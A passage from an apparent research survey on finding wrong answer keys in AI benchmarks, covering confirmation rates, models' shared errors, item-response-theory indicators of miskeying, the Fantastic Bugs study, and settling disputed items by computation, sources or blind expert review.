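| RewardBench and RM-Bench | All 108 models rejected the label | The two researchers | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| TRUE | An ensemble of two models preferred the other label | Two of the researchers | 84 of 182 (46%) |
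| PRISM-Physics | One model failed every attempt | Physicists | 26 of 74 (35%) |
| PHYBench | One model failed every attempt | Physicists | 13 of 56 (23%) |

Stricter agreement raises the rate when everything else stays the same, as the confidence results for TRUE show. But strictness can't explain the order of this table, because a single-model rule produced both the lowest rate and one of the highest.

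The physics benchmarks UGPhysics and PHYBench have similar shares of known defects, 18 and 13 in 100 questions, but reviewers confirmed defects in 82% of the disputed questions on UGPhysics and only 23% on PHYBench. The rates differ because the evaluator rejected correct answers to 40 sound PHYBench questions, which were then added to the reviewers' list. Without them, the list would have had 16 questions, 13 of them defective, for a rate of 81%. Comparing the answers properly before calling in an expert can avoid most of this work.

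The confirmation rate also depends on how common defects are. At least 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions (43%) are defective, and 12 of the 116 that the researchers kept (10%) also had every attempt marked wrong. If only 5% of the questions on another benchmark were defective, and the same model failed every attempt on all of those and on 10% of the sound ones, the same rule would have a confirmation rate of about 34%.

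The strength of the models matters because weak models add their own mistakes to the list of disputed items. On the cleaned version of MMLU high school mathematics, the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested missed about 20 of 268 questions on average, but OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, missed only one. The researchers had removed two defective questions. If o1 had missed both of those, two thirds of its misses would have been due to the benchmark, compared with 5% for the average model. This may also partly explain why Wang and colleagues, in 2024, traced so few of GPT-4o's misses on MMLU-Pro to the answer key.

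The rate also depends on where the answer key came from. Vendrow and colleagues found no defects in two of their logic sets, whose keys came from the program that generated the questions, so the models were wrong in every dispute there. A transcript is less reliable, but a reviewer can check it against the recording. A label for the better of two replies is harder to confirm, because people can disagree about which is better without either being mistaken. Land and Bikel's rate rises from 81% to 100% if the five subjective items count as defects.

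Reviewers' knowledge and independence matter most when a question leaves room for judgment. Vendrow and colleagues compared their verdicts on 100 high school mathematics items with those in MMLU-Redux, and the two differed on only one. Vendrow and colleagues concluded that MMLU-Redux had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on that item. But on TRUE, Nahum and colleagues also had three crowd workers label each of 400 examples, and the workers agreed with each other barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.07). The confirmation rate would have meant very little if these workers had judged the disputes.

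Knowing the models' answer may also make reviewers find it more convincing. The experts who judged TRUE saw neither label, but Land and Bikel knew that every model had rejected the labels they were inspecting, and the physicists read GPT-5.6-Sol's responses along with the official solutions. That knowledge may have raised the rates in those two audits, though nobody has measured by how much.

Several of these audits also began with benchmarks that already looked doubtful. Lebryk and colleagues chose VoxPopuli because its transcripts were known to contain many errors, and Ansari and colleagues began their audit because the models' low scores didn't match physicists' experience of using them. In audits of some other benchmarks, reviewers mostly upheld the official answers. So a researcher with a new list of disputes, such as the 134 unchecked candidates from MMStar, can't assume that any of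 these rates applies to it. Checking a random sample of 40 items would give the list's rate to within about 15 percentage points.

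## Shared model errors that look like wrong keys

Reviewers who check a disputed answer sometimes find that the key was right and the models all made the same mistake. In those cases, anyone who trusted the models' agreement would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers who have looked for the cause have often found it in the question as much as in the models.

### Answers that fit only some of the conditions

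Some of the clearest examples come from a set of Dutch word puzzles introduced in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026). Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word. In one, the clues are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. The puzzles are not multiple choice, and a model's answer must match the official word exactly, apart from capitalization.

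Wrong keys are almost impossible here because van Noord and Voors started from the answer. They took words that have a disambiguation page on Dutch Wikipedia, which lists the different things a name can refer to, and turned three of each word's listed meanings into clues, so the official answer fits all three. The main risk is that a second word fits them too. They looked for such words before release but couldn't rule out every other word in the language.

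Van Noord and Voors tested 25 models and gave each one every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time. This produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to review, so they checked all the errors that three models and one human solver made in a single run, and then every other answer that had occurred at least six times. There were 532 of these recurring answers, and they accepted three. None of the three was a real rival to the key, because all were forms of the official word, such as the plural *noten* where the key had *noot*, which means both "note" and "nut".

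This result is weaker evidence of agreement between models than it seems. Van Noord and Voors point out that one model could produce six identical answers by itself. Some of their experiments also gave models only one or two of the clues, so a word that fit those clues but not the rest was a reasonable guess. Most of the models were also poor at the task. The best open-weight model solved 39% of the puzzles, and many solved less than 20%.

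The errors of the strongest models are a better test. In the run that the researchers checked in full, the program marked 21 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 from its GPT-5.6 Luna as wrong, not counting puzzles the models left blank. Three of Sol's answers (14%) and three of Luna's (10%) were as good as the official one, compared with 0.6% of the recurring answers. In two puzzles, both models gave the same valid alternative. The clues in one of these were a caregiver, a member of a religious order and a relative. The official answer was *zuster* (sister), but both models answered *broeder* (brother), which fits just as well. As in the audits of other benchmarks, the disputed answers of stronger models were more often valid, but most were still wrong.

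Most of those wrong answers fit some of the clues. Of Sol's 21 wrong answers, 13 fit two clues and three fit only one. Of Luna's 30, 16 fit two and seven fit one. Several models can easily give the same partly correct answer. In the *advocaat* puzzle, *boer* (farmer) is a profession and part of the name of another football coach, Frank de Boer, so any model that ignored the drink clue could choose it. Sol found the official word 63% of the time with two clues and 88% with all three, so the last clue often rules out other candidates.

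A reviewer can quickly expose this kind of error by finding a clue that the answer doesn't fit. This check works for any exam question that states several conditions, and it doesn't require knowing how the models reached their answer.

### Default conventions and missing details

Other shared answers come from a convention that every model follows. Liu names this as the main cause of the shared errors on GPQA Diamond, where four models unanimously contradicted the key on six problems:

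| Problem | Answer from all four models | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Titration | pH 4.26 at 25% and 8.52 at equivalence | 4.26; 8.52 |
| Physics question with several correct statements | 1, 2, and 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1,900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g |
| Absorption line in distant gas | An answer based on the 21 cm hydrogen line | Cold atomic interstellar medium |
| Product of a fluorination | The difluoro product, without its stereochemistry | The product with its stereochemistry |
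| Protons in a synchrocyclotron | 2,500 revolutions | 3,536 revolutions |

The first two are grader errors, and Liu counts the other four as real errors.

The models probably didn't see GPQA's answer options, which matters for judging those four because the options show which unit to use and how much detail to give. Liu's printed prompt contains only the problem, and the panel's most common answer matched the key on 37% of the items. The seven models in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, which did choose among the options, averaged 88%. Some of those models are newer than Liu's, but even GPT-OSS 120B, released in 2025, scored 78%. The answers in the table were therefore probably given without options, but the program compared them with official answers written for a multiple-choice test.

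This matters most for the enthalpy problem. The two answers are the same quantity in different units, so the models are wrong only if the question asked for a value per gram. Chemists normally give an enthalpy of formation (the heat a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements) per mole. If the question didn't specify a unit, the mistake was using one of the multiple-choice options as the answer to an open question.

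The absorption-line answer is also better than Liu's verdict implies. The problem describes a line with an energy of 3.9 millionths of an electronvolt (μeV), seen at a distance of 2.1 billion parsecs. Hydrogen's 21 cm line has an energy of 5.9 μeV at its source, but the expansion of the universe stretches the light and lowers its energy. A simple estimate from Hubble's law is that, at that distance, this lowers the energy by a factor of about 1.5, to 3.9 μeV. The models had therefore identified the right line. Atomic hydrogen produces this line, and astronomers see it in absorption mainly where the gas is cold, which leads to the official answer. Liu doesn't quote the models' final answers, but if they named the line and not the gas, the only step left was to identify the gas, and they would probably have done that if they had been shown the answer options.

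In the fluorination problem, the models had the right atoms in the right places but left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space. Two molecules that differ only in that arrangement can be different compounds. If the question asked for the full structure, the models' answers were incomplete but not false. None of the four models specified an arrangement, so their agreement is not evidence against the one in the key.

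Only the synchrocyclotron answers contradict each other outright. In this machine, a proton crosses a gap twice in each revolution and gains energy from the voltage across it. The official number of revolutions is √2 times the models' number, to within rounding. This would happen if the models' calculations used the peak voltage for every crossing, while the official solution used the voltage an eighth of a cycle away from the peak, which is only 71% of the maximum. At that lower voltage, the protons need √2 times as many revolutions to reach the same energy. If the problem states when the protons cross, all four models missed a condition. If it doesn't, the official answer depends on an assumption that the reader can't know.

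These verdicts greatly affect how reliable the panel's agreement looks. Liu reports that the panel was right on 77% of the GPQA items where it was unanimous, or 20 out of 26. Correcting the two grader errors raises this to 22, or 85%. If the enthalpy and absorption-line answers also count as right, the total is 24, or 92%. With so few items, a reviewer's judgment about which answers are equivalent can affect the result as much as the models' answers do.

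### Distractors that are partly true

Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of units and missing detail, but they give models another way to agree on a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 questions with four options each, and their accuracy ranged from 58% to 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model matched the key. But a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than four of the individual models.

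If the models' errors had been independent, with the same average accuracy of about 75%, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead it differed from the key on about 48 questions. The researchers conclude that no method of combining the answers could have recovered the right ones without the key. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because they report only a simple vote, which gives the weakest models as much weight as the strongest. Liu also found that a vote doesn't beat the best model on a panel when the models differ greatly in strength.

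The 87% rate at which failing models chose the same distractor should also be compared with the rate expected by chance, which is higher than one in three because the 87% apparently describes whichever distractor was most popular. An average of five or six models missed each question that any model missed. If five models choose among three distractors at random, the most popular one gets 56% of their choices on average. Questions that only one model missed automatically show 100% agreement, and the paper doesn't specify whether they count towards the 87%. The models still agreed more than chance can explain, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

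To find out why the models failed, the researchers inspected the ten hardest questions, where at most one model matched the key. In two of them, the official answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific option. One of these, which all 15 models missed, asks which authority is competent in a consumer-protection matter. The answer is "both", so an option that names only one authority would be partly true, and a model that identified it as true without checking the other options would choose it.

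Another of the ten depends on a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court, which the researchers believe is too recent for the models to have learned. If a ruling changes the law and the models have learned only the older rule, they will agree on that rule whichever company made them, and their answer may have been correct before the ruling. A question that asks about the law at a stated date would distinguish this error from a wrong key.

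Several of the remaining questions are flawed. Two refer to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, one is ambiguous, and one has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Another asks when criminal law begins to protect life, which legal scholars dispute. Four or five of the ten hardest questions are therefore hard or impossible to score fairly, but the researchers flagged only the one with the inconsistent percentage for correction.

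The paper describes the models' errors as shared misconceptions, but none of the causes it gives for these ten questions is a false belief that many people hold. None of Liu's six problems clearly involves one either. Misconceptions may explain some of the other errors, for which the paper gives no individual causes. The published cases are better evidence that models stop too early or lack information than that they have all learned the same falsehood.

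How much of the disagreement comes from model errors also depends on how accurate the key is. Students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions, including some with free-text answers. A legal assistant reviewed each question, a specialist then assessed it, and the two decided together whether to keep it. They rejected 42 questions and edited 93% of the rest. But three specialists covered ten areas of law, and most areas had only one specialist. No second specialist answered the questions independently, so a mistake by the first could remain in the key.

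The researchers could use the models' results to look for such mistakes. At most three models matched the key on 27 of the 305 questions. The paper classifies the ten hardest of these but reports no individual findings for the other 17. The key's answers to those 17 are therefore accepted because nobody has shown them to be wrong, which is weaker support than an independent check.

### GPQA Diamond items that remain open

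Some disputes over answer keys stay open because few people can judge them. Land and Bikel's statistical indicator flagged six GPQA Diamond items on which the models' answers resembled those on items with wrong keys, but they lacked the expertise to judge these items and let the keys stand. Keeping the official keys is a reasonable starting point because experts checked GPQA Diamond, but those checks don't explain the models' answers, and experts can share an error too.

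*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* also lists suspicious items in GPQA Diamond, along with others from four more benchmarks. The researchers flagged an item if the models' answers conflicted with the key or if it needed review by hand. The number of flags varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions used | Average accuracy of the seven models | Flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
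| MedQA | 500 | 95.1% | 1 (0.2%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 88.3% | 4 (2.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 86.1% | 20 (4.0%) |
| SuperGPQA | 500 | 66.3% | 49 (9.8%) |
| MedXpertQA | 500 | 48.9% | 66 (13.2%) |

The lower the models' accuracy, the more questions the researchers flagged. Wrong keys can't account for most of the difference, although they would produce the same pattern by lowering accuracy and creating disputes. Even if all 66 flagged keys in MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, were wrong and every model missed all of those questions, removing them would raise the average accuracy only from 48.9% to 56.3%. The models would still miss over two fifths of the remaining questions, and models that miss so many will sometimes give the same wrong answer.

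Results on MedQA, which also tests medical knowledge, suggest that difficulty matters more than subject. The same seven models did well on it, and the researchers flagged only one of its 500 questions. But a question that is hard for a model may also be hard for the person who writes its key, so some of the 66 disputes may well come from wrong keys, though the flags alone don't show which.

On GPQA Diamond, the seven models missed an average of about 23 of the 198 items each, but all seven chose the same unofficial option on only two, numbers 17 and 106. Even if both were model errors rather than wrong keys, the rate of unanimous shared errors would be only about 1%. Liu's figure of 3% for the same benchmark was probably higher mainly because it included answers that were correct or incomplete but not in the official form.

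Of the three items that the researchers checked by hand, only item 17 probably has a wrong key. The models unanimously disagreed with that key, but not with the keys for item 89, which is ambiguous, or item 126, which repeats a distractor. Three items are too few to estimate how many of the flagged keys in the other benchmarks are wrong.

The two papers don't establish whether any of these items are also among Liu's six problems, because Liu only describes the problems and *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* only gives item numbers. However, the counts show that at most two of the four problems that Liu counts as real errors can be among those on which all seven models agreed against the key. At least two of Liu's four shared errors therefore probably depended on the question format or on the models in that panel.

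Item 106 is the most obvious one for an expert to check. All seven models chose the same option instead of the official answer, as they did on item 17, but the researchers don't report checking item 106 by hand.

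## Response patterns that point to a wrong key

Counting the models that reject a key gives every model equal weight. Exam writers also look at which candidates reject it. If strong candidates miss an item more often than weak ones, the item may be *miskeyed*, meaning its official answer is wrong. Candidates who know the subject choose the correct answer and lose the mark, while some who guess pick the keyed answer and gain it.

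### Item discrimination

*Item discrimination* measures how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Psychometrics for physicians*, a guide to medical exams, defines it as the share of high performers who answer correctly minus the share of low performers who do. It runs from −1 to +1, and a value above 0.20 usually indicates a good item. For example, an item's discrimination is 0.30 if 80% of high performers and 50% of low performers answer correctly, and −0.25 if those shares are 20% and 45%.

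A negative discrimination value is a reason to review an item, but it doesn't identify the fault. *Effective use of Item Analysis to improve the Reliability and Validity* found negative values for 28 of the 800 questions in eight undergraduate medical exams. The examiners review each of these questions closely and drop it from their question bank. The paper lists the usual causes as flaws in the item, poor distractors, vague wording and controversial subject matter.

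For AI benchmarks, researchers often use a correlation instead. They score each model 1 or 0 on an item and correlate these scores with the models' scores on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this for 66 older models on 567 MMLU items. The correlation was 0.84 on one item. It was near zero or negative on two others, where some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. A smaller share of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, answered by 72 newer models, had low correlations. Some items still had them despite the expert review, and the paper names miskeying as one possible cause, along with ambiguity, unintended cues and skills that the rest of the test rarely measures.

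An item's discrimination among models can differ from its discrimination among people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) calculated the discrimination of reading-comprehension items from the answers of 42 models and compared the results with data from human test-takers. Within each level of language proficiency, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.231. Negative discrimination in a panel of models may therefore reflect something peculiar to models rather than a wrong key.

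### The four-parameter curve

A correlation near zero can mean that an item is miskeyed, or that it is so hard that nearly every model guesses. Land and Bikel try to separate these cases with a curve from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that relate a candidate's ability to the chance of a correct answer. The curve is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where P is the probability that a model matches the key and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The other symbols are:

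- θ, the model's ability, on a scale where the panel's average is about 0 and its standard deviation about 1;
- b, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends;
- a, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the curve bends around b;
- c, the probability that a very weak model matches the key, often close to chance;
- d, the *ceiling*, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key.

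For a sound item, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will find the right answer. If the key is wrong, the strongest models choose the right answer instead, so d is close to 0 and the curve falls as ability rises.

Before fitting any curves, Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. They also removed the 1,685 on which all the text-writing models gave the same answer, including the 27 that all of them missed, since such items show no trend with ability. That left 19,164 items, which they analysed as follows:

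1. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 well-behaved items, those whose results correlated at more than 0.2 with the models' scores on the rest of the same subset. For this step they fixed c at the chance level and d at 1. Leaving out the suspicious items keeps most wrong keys from distorting the ability scale.
2. They held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Each time, they chose the a, b and c that made the observed results most probable.
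3. They took the logarithm of that probability and averaged it over the models, which gives the *log-likelihood* ℓ of each fit. The indicator is the difference, Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1). If it is positive, the falling curve explains the results better than the rising one, and they flag the item.

When d was estimated directly, most items had a ceiling of almost exactly 1 (12,357 items) or almost exactly 0 (151 items), and items at the same extreme can't be ranked against each other. The fitting procedure also sometimes settled on a poor curve. For one mislabelled item it gave d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but comparing the two forced fits flagged the item.

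An example with invented response rates shows how the indicator works. A panel of 100 models, sorted by ability into five groups of 20, answers two items. One item is hard but sound, and the other is keyed to a wrong answer that weak models often give.

| Ability of the group (θ) | Match the key, hard sound item | Match the key, miskeyed item |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 15% | 50% |
| −0.75 | 15% | 45% |
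| 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 5% |
| Whole panel | 27% | 27% |
| Log-likelihood with d = 1 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| Log-likelihood with d = 0 | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| Δℓ | −0.05 | +0.09 |

On both items, 73% of the panel disagree with the key, so a simple count of disagreement can't distinguish them. They differ in how agreement with the key changes with ability. Agreement falls as ability rises on the miskeyed item, so the best fit for a rising curve is a flat line at 27%. A falling curve fits the sound item just as poorly, because agreement there rises with ability.

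Over 100 models, a difference of 0.09 per model makes the observed results about 7,000 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one. That calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent once ability is accounted for. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they aren't, so the evidence is actually weaker.

### How well the indicator finds wrong labels

Using the 114 models' results on seven benchmarks, the method flagged 874 of the 20,986 items. To find out how many of the official answers were wrong, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as a judge. For each item, GPT-5.4 read arguments from up to three strong models for the official answer and up to three for the main alternative, then classified the official answer as correct, wrong or subjective.

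They compared the indicator with simpler ways of ranking the same items by how suspicious they look. These percentages leave out subjective items:

| What the ranking uses | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with scores on the other items | 98% | 88% |
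| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

Most of the improvement over a simple count comes from giving more weight to strong models. A benchmark's maintainer could get most of that improvement without fitting any curves, by counting how many of the ten best models disagree with each key. The test-makers' correlation does as well as Δℓ in the top 100 but worse further down the list.

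GPT-5.4 judged 81% of all 874 flagged items wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. But 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is about 550, so the method flags only a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 would judge wrong or subjective.

The results also cover far more labels for the better of several replies than exam keys. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items. Only 32 come from the three sets with exam-style questions: 21 from the multiple-choice version of MATH, six from GPQA Diamond and five from GSM-MC. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items (those with Δℓ above 0.05) by hand, except in GPQA. All 19 from MATH and GSM-MC were defective, but only one, the basketball item about Sasha, had a wrong key in the strict sense. The others were the 16 MATH items with duplicate options, the carriage question and the apple question. For exam-style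 questions, then, a high Δℓ was a reliable sign that the item needed repair, but seldom that another option should replace the key.

The method needs a fairly large panel of models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models, chosen to preserve the full range of ability. The share of wrong labels in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven, a simple count of disagreement did slightly better, at 75%. Seven models of similar strength would probably do worse, since their answers would show almost nothing about how responses change with ability.

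GPT-5.4 was both a panel member and the judge, which is a more serious concern. When Land and Bikel removed it from the panel and repeated the analysis, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.999), and the figure for the top 100 stayed at 98%. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5.4's own answers had raised the ranking of items it later called wrong.

A check by GPT-5.4 doesn't rule out an error that it shares with other strong models. If they all reject a correct answer, the method flags the item, and GPT-5.4 is likely to confirm the flag because it makes the same mistake. Land and Bikel make the same point about biases shared across the panel. When they reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes upheld an official answer that they would have called subjective. The 95% is therefore best read as how often one strong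 model agrees with the trend among the others.

### *Fantastic Bugs* and its expert reviewers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had people judge most of the flagged items. Their statistical argument starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score holds all the information in the results about the model's ability, and results on different items are independent once ability is known, then the probability of a correct answer must have the form σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. This is Land and Bikel's curve with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1. Every item then gets easier as ability rises, so models that do well on one item should tend to do well on any other. An item whose results correlate negatively with results on the other items breaks this pattern.

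Truong and colleagues measured such violations with several statistics:

- *Item-total correlation* compares the models' results on an item with their total scores.
- *Item scalability* adds up how strongly an item's results vary together with those of every other item, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- *Tetrachoric correlation* treats each right or wrong answer as the visible outcome of a hidden continuous score that either does or doesn't pass a threshold. It estimates how the hidden scores for two items correlate, and the researchers average this over all pairs that include the item in question.

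They first tried these statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had judged invalid. Each one found invalid questions faster than simpler methods did, but missed some that another caught. For the main study, they used tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed GSM8K and high school mathematics. For common-sense questions and five other MMLU subjects, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

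The paper's highest result among the nine benchmarks was 84%, with flaws confirmed in 42 of the 50 items. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, instead presents 84% as the result across all nine and quotes Truong to the same effect.

The 84% also includes ambiguous questions and grader errors, so it is not a rate of wrong keys. One of the wrong keys the reviewers found is for a GSM8K problem in which four girls raise $750, $430, $300 and $700 for a carnival. The total is $2,180, but the key is 2,280 because its author added 400 instead of Sarah's 300. Grader errors were much more common. On a problem about the cost of popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid. About 93% of those were grader errors,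 and only about one question had a wrong key.

A grader error can produce the same trend as a wrong key if the better models tend to write answers in a form the grading program rejects. Such flaws can also distort the ability scale. Truong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which had the third-lowest score of the models compared on GSM8K before Vendrow and colleagues revised the benchmark, and the second-highest afterwards. On the unrevised test, any statistic based on total scores would rank DeepSeek-R1 as a weak model, and its correct answers that differed from the key would count as a weak model's mistakes.

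Negative correlations can have other causes. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, who runs a technology company. The prompt is supposed to tempt models into a harmful stereotype. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better, so the item rewarded misunderstanding. Truong and colleagues also show mathematically that when a benchmark measures several skills, two sound items that depend on very different skills can correlate negatively.

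Their panels had between 40 and 91 models, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the statistics became more precise as they added more models, models from more organisations, and larger and newer models. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is consistent with Land and Bikel's finding that little was lost with 57 models but much more with 15. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* data release includes results for 21,905 items and 180 models, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. The release records whether each model's answer matched the key, but not which answer it gave.

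### When strong models converge on a distractor

All these methods assume that a stronger model is more likely to match a correct key. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this fails when weak models guess and strong ones converge on a plausible distractor. On a correctly keyed four-option item of this kind, the weakest models might match the key 25% of the time and the strongest 5%. A miskeyed item can produce the same rates. Δℓ depends only on those rates and the models' abilities, so it would be the same for both items. Land and Bikel suspect that this explains the GPQA Diamond items they flagged but left unresolved.

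Distractors that attract models of a certain ability are common. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 189 models to fit a separate curve to every option of 31,554 items. In many recent benchmarks, an average of more than one distractor per item was the most likely answer at some level of ability. For example, on an item from a school science test, models with partial knowledge tended to choose "Saturn" instead of the correct answer, "the Sun".

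Such an item will look miskeyed if the strongest models in a panel have only partial knowledge. Once better models join, the share of models that match the key should rise again. Land and Bikel's curve goes in only one direction, so it can't represent a fall followed by a rise, and its fit will depend on how many models are on each side of the low point.

The counts in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* may overstate the danger for today's reasoning models, because Fei and colleagues had every model answer without reasoning first. They also assumed the official keys were correct, so if a key is wrong, their analysis treats the correct answer as a distractor that attracts the best models.

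Repeating the analysis as stronger models appear gives some further evidence. If a tempting distractor misled the earlier models, newer ones should begin to match the key, but if the key is wrong, they should reject it more consistently. Land and Bikel recommend rerunning their method, since it needs only each model's results on each item. A change towards the key would still be ambiguous, because newer models may have seen the benchmark's answers during training.

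Recording which option each model chose can also help when the panel of models is small. Fei and colleagues estimate that these choices provide about twice as much information about a model's ability as right-or-wrong scores alone. Their method gave useful estimates from as few as five models, while methods that used only right-or-wrong scores became unstable. However, they tested how well the method predicted new results, not whether it could find wrong keys.

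### Models that side with a flagged key

Land and Bikel also looked at which models agree with a flagged label when most strong models reject it. Their panel includes six *reward models*, which only score replies and which developers use to train other models. On the benchmarks that compare replies, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Reward models showed no such tendency on the factual multiple-choice questions.

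One possible explanation is that Skywork-Reward V2's training data included the labels. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. Another is that the developers fitted the model too closely to these benchmarks, for instance by using them to choose between versions or generating training data that resembled them. The developers have not released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel couldn't search it for the flagged items.

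The model could also have learned the rule that produced the labels without having seen the labels. Land and Bikel allow for this possibility in general terms, and it is worth taking seriously because more than two thirds of the flagged items come from RM-Bench, whose hardest setting favours the shorter, unformatted reply. A reward model trained to disregard length and formatting would agree with many of those labels, and on pairs where both replies are defensible, its choice wouldn't be wrong.

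This explanation works less well for plain errors, such as when the officially preferred reply gives code in the wrong programming language. If a model agrees with the key on many items like that, it has probably learned the labels or something close to them. Its agreement with the key on a disputed item is then not evidence that the key is right. Restricting the comparison to errors that anyone can verify would help separate these explanations.

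One such model in a panel of 114 has little effect on Δℓ, but several strong ones could hide a wrong key. Suppose the 20 strongest models in the invented example had learned the wrong key and matched it 95% of the time instead of 5%. Δℓ for the miskeyed item would fall from 0.09 to about −0.14, lower than the value for the sound item, so the method would not flag the miskeyed item.

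## Settling a disputed item with evidence from outside the panel

Response patterns show which keys deserve a second look, but they consist of the models' own answers. To decide who is right, a reviewer needs evidence that would have come out the same if the models had answered differently. This table ranks the main kinds by that standard:

| Evidence | How the models could influence it | What it can miss |
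|---|---|---|
| Computation or formal proof | They can't, if a person can check it | The calculation may answer a different question from the one asked |
| The item's original source | They can't, if it is older than the models | The source may be wrong, or someone may have changed the item since |
| Experts who see neither the key nor the votes | Only if the experts consult similar models | Ordinary mistakes, and errors common among experts |
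| Experts who see both answers | A fluent answer may persuade them | The same, plus errors they would have caught by solving the item themselves |
| Another model as judge | It may have learned the same errors | Any error it shares with the panel |

The order reflects independence from the models, not accuracy. A textbook owes nothing to the models and can still be wrong.

### Computation and formal proof

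A calculation settles the hawk question, and anyone can check the result without calculus. If you divide the curve into nine pieces, each 10 metres wide, and join their ends with straight lines, the lines add up to 208.9 metres, just under the correct 209.1.

A calculation can also show that an official answer is wrong without deriving the right one. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard questions whose physics part the Yale team audited. The official answer to one algebraic geometry question was a formula for the dimension of a space that depends on a number n. Calculating the dimension in small cases gave different results from the formula, which was enough to reject it. The correct formula is n(n + 1)/2.

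A calculation can't settle how an item should be read. Another item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding differences on the hardware can make the two runs diverge slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. The correction depends on reading the question as one about the algorithm, and an experiment on a real machine might support the old key.

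Formal proof has a similar gap. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, describes 68 mathematical problems stated in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of them, and Epoch AI used an AI system to translate the other 18. A proof that passes Lean's checks settles the original problem only if the translation is faithful, and Epoch AI warns that its translations may contain errors. If a model translates a disputed item, a person therefore needs to compare the formal statement with the original question.

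### Sources and experts

Tracing an item to its source can show that the key is wrong and how the error arose, as SciBench did for the hawk question. But the source may have its own errors, and its answer may no longer fit the item. A reviewer who traced the virus item from MMLU-Pro to MMLU would find the same key, apoptosis, and could miss that MMLU-Pro had added a second defensible option.

When no source or calculation is available, the best evidence comes from an expert who solves the item without seeing the key or the votes. If that expert agrees with the models, it is because they reached the same answer independently. At least two experts are needed, because the two researchers in Nahum and colleagues' study often disagreed at first.

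Solving items from scratch is slow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in FrontierMath, its set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Checking someone else's solution is faster, but reviewers may then accept a hidden assumption that they would not have made themselves. As a compromise, each expert can write down an answer or an approach before looking at the key and the models' answers.

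### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Expert errors also distort the totals in an audit. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for reviewers who judge whether a model's answers are correct. It uses four quantities:

- θ is the true share of the model's answers that are correct;
- r is the share that the reviewers accept;
- s_H is the probability that they accept a correct answer;
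- α_H is the probability that they accept an incorrect one.

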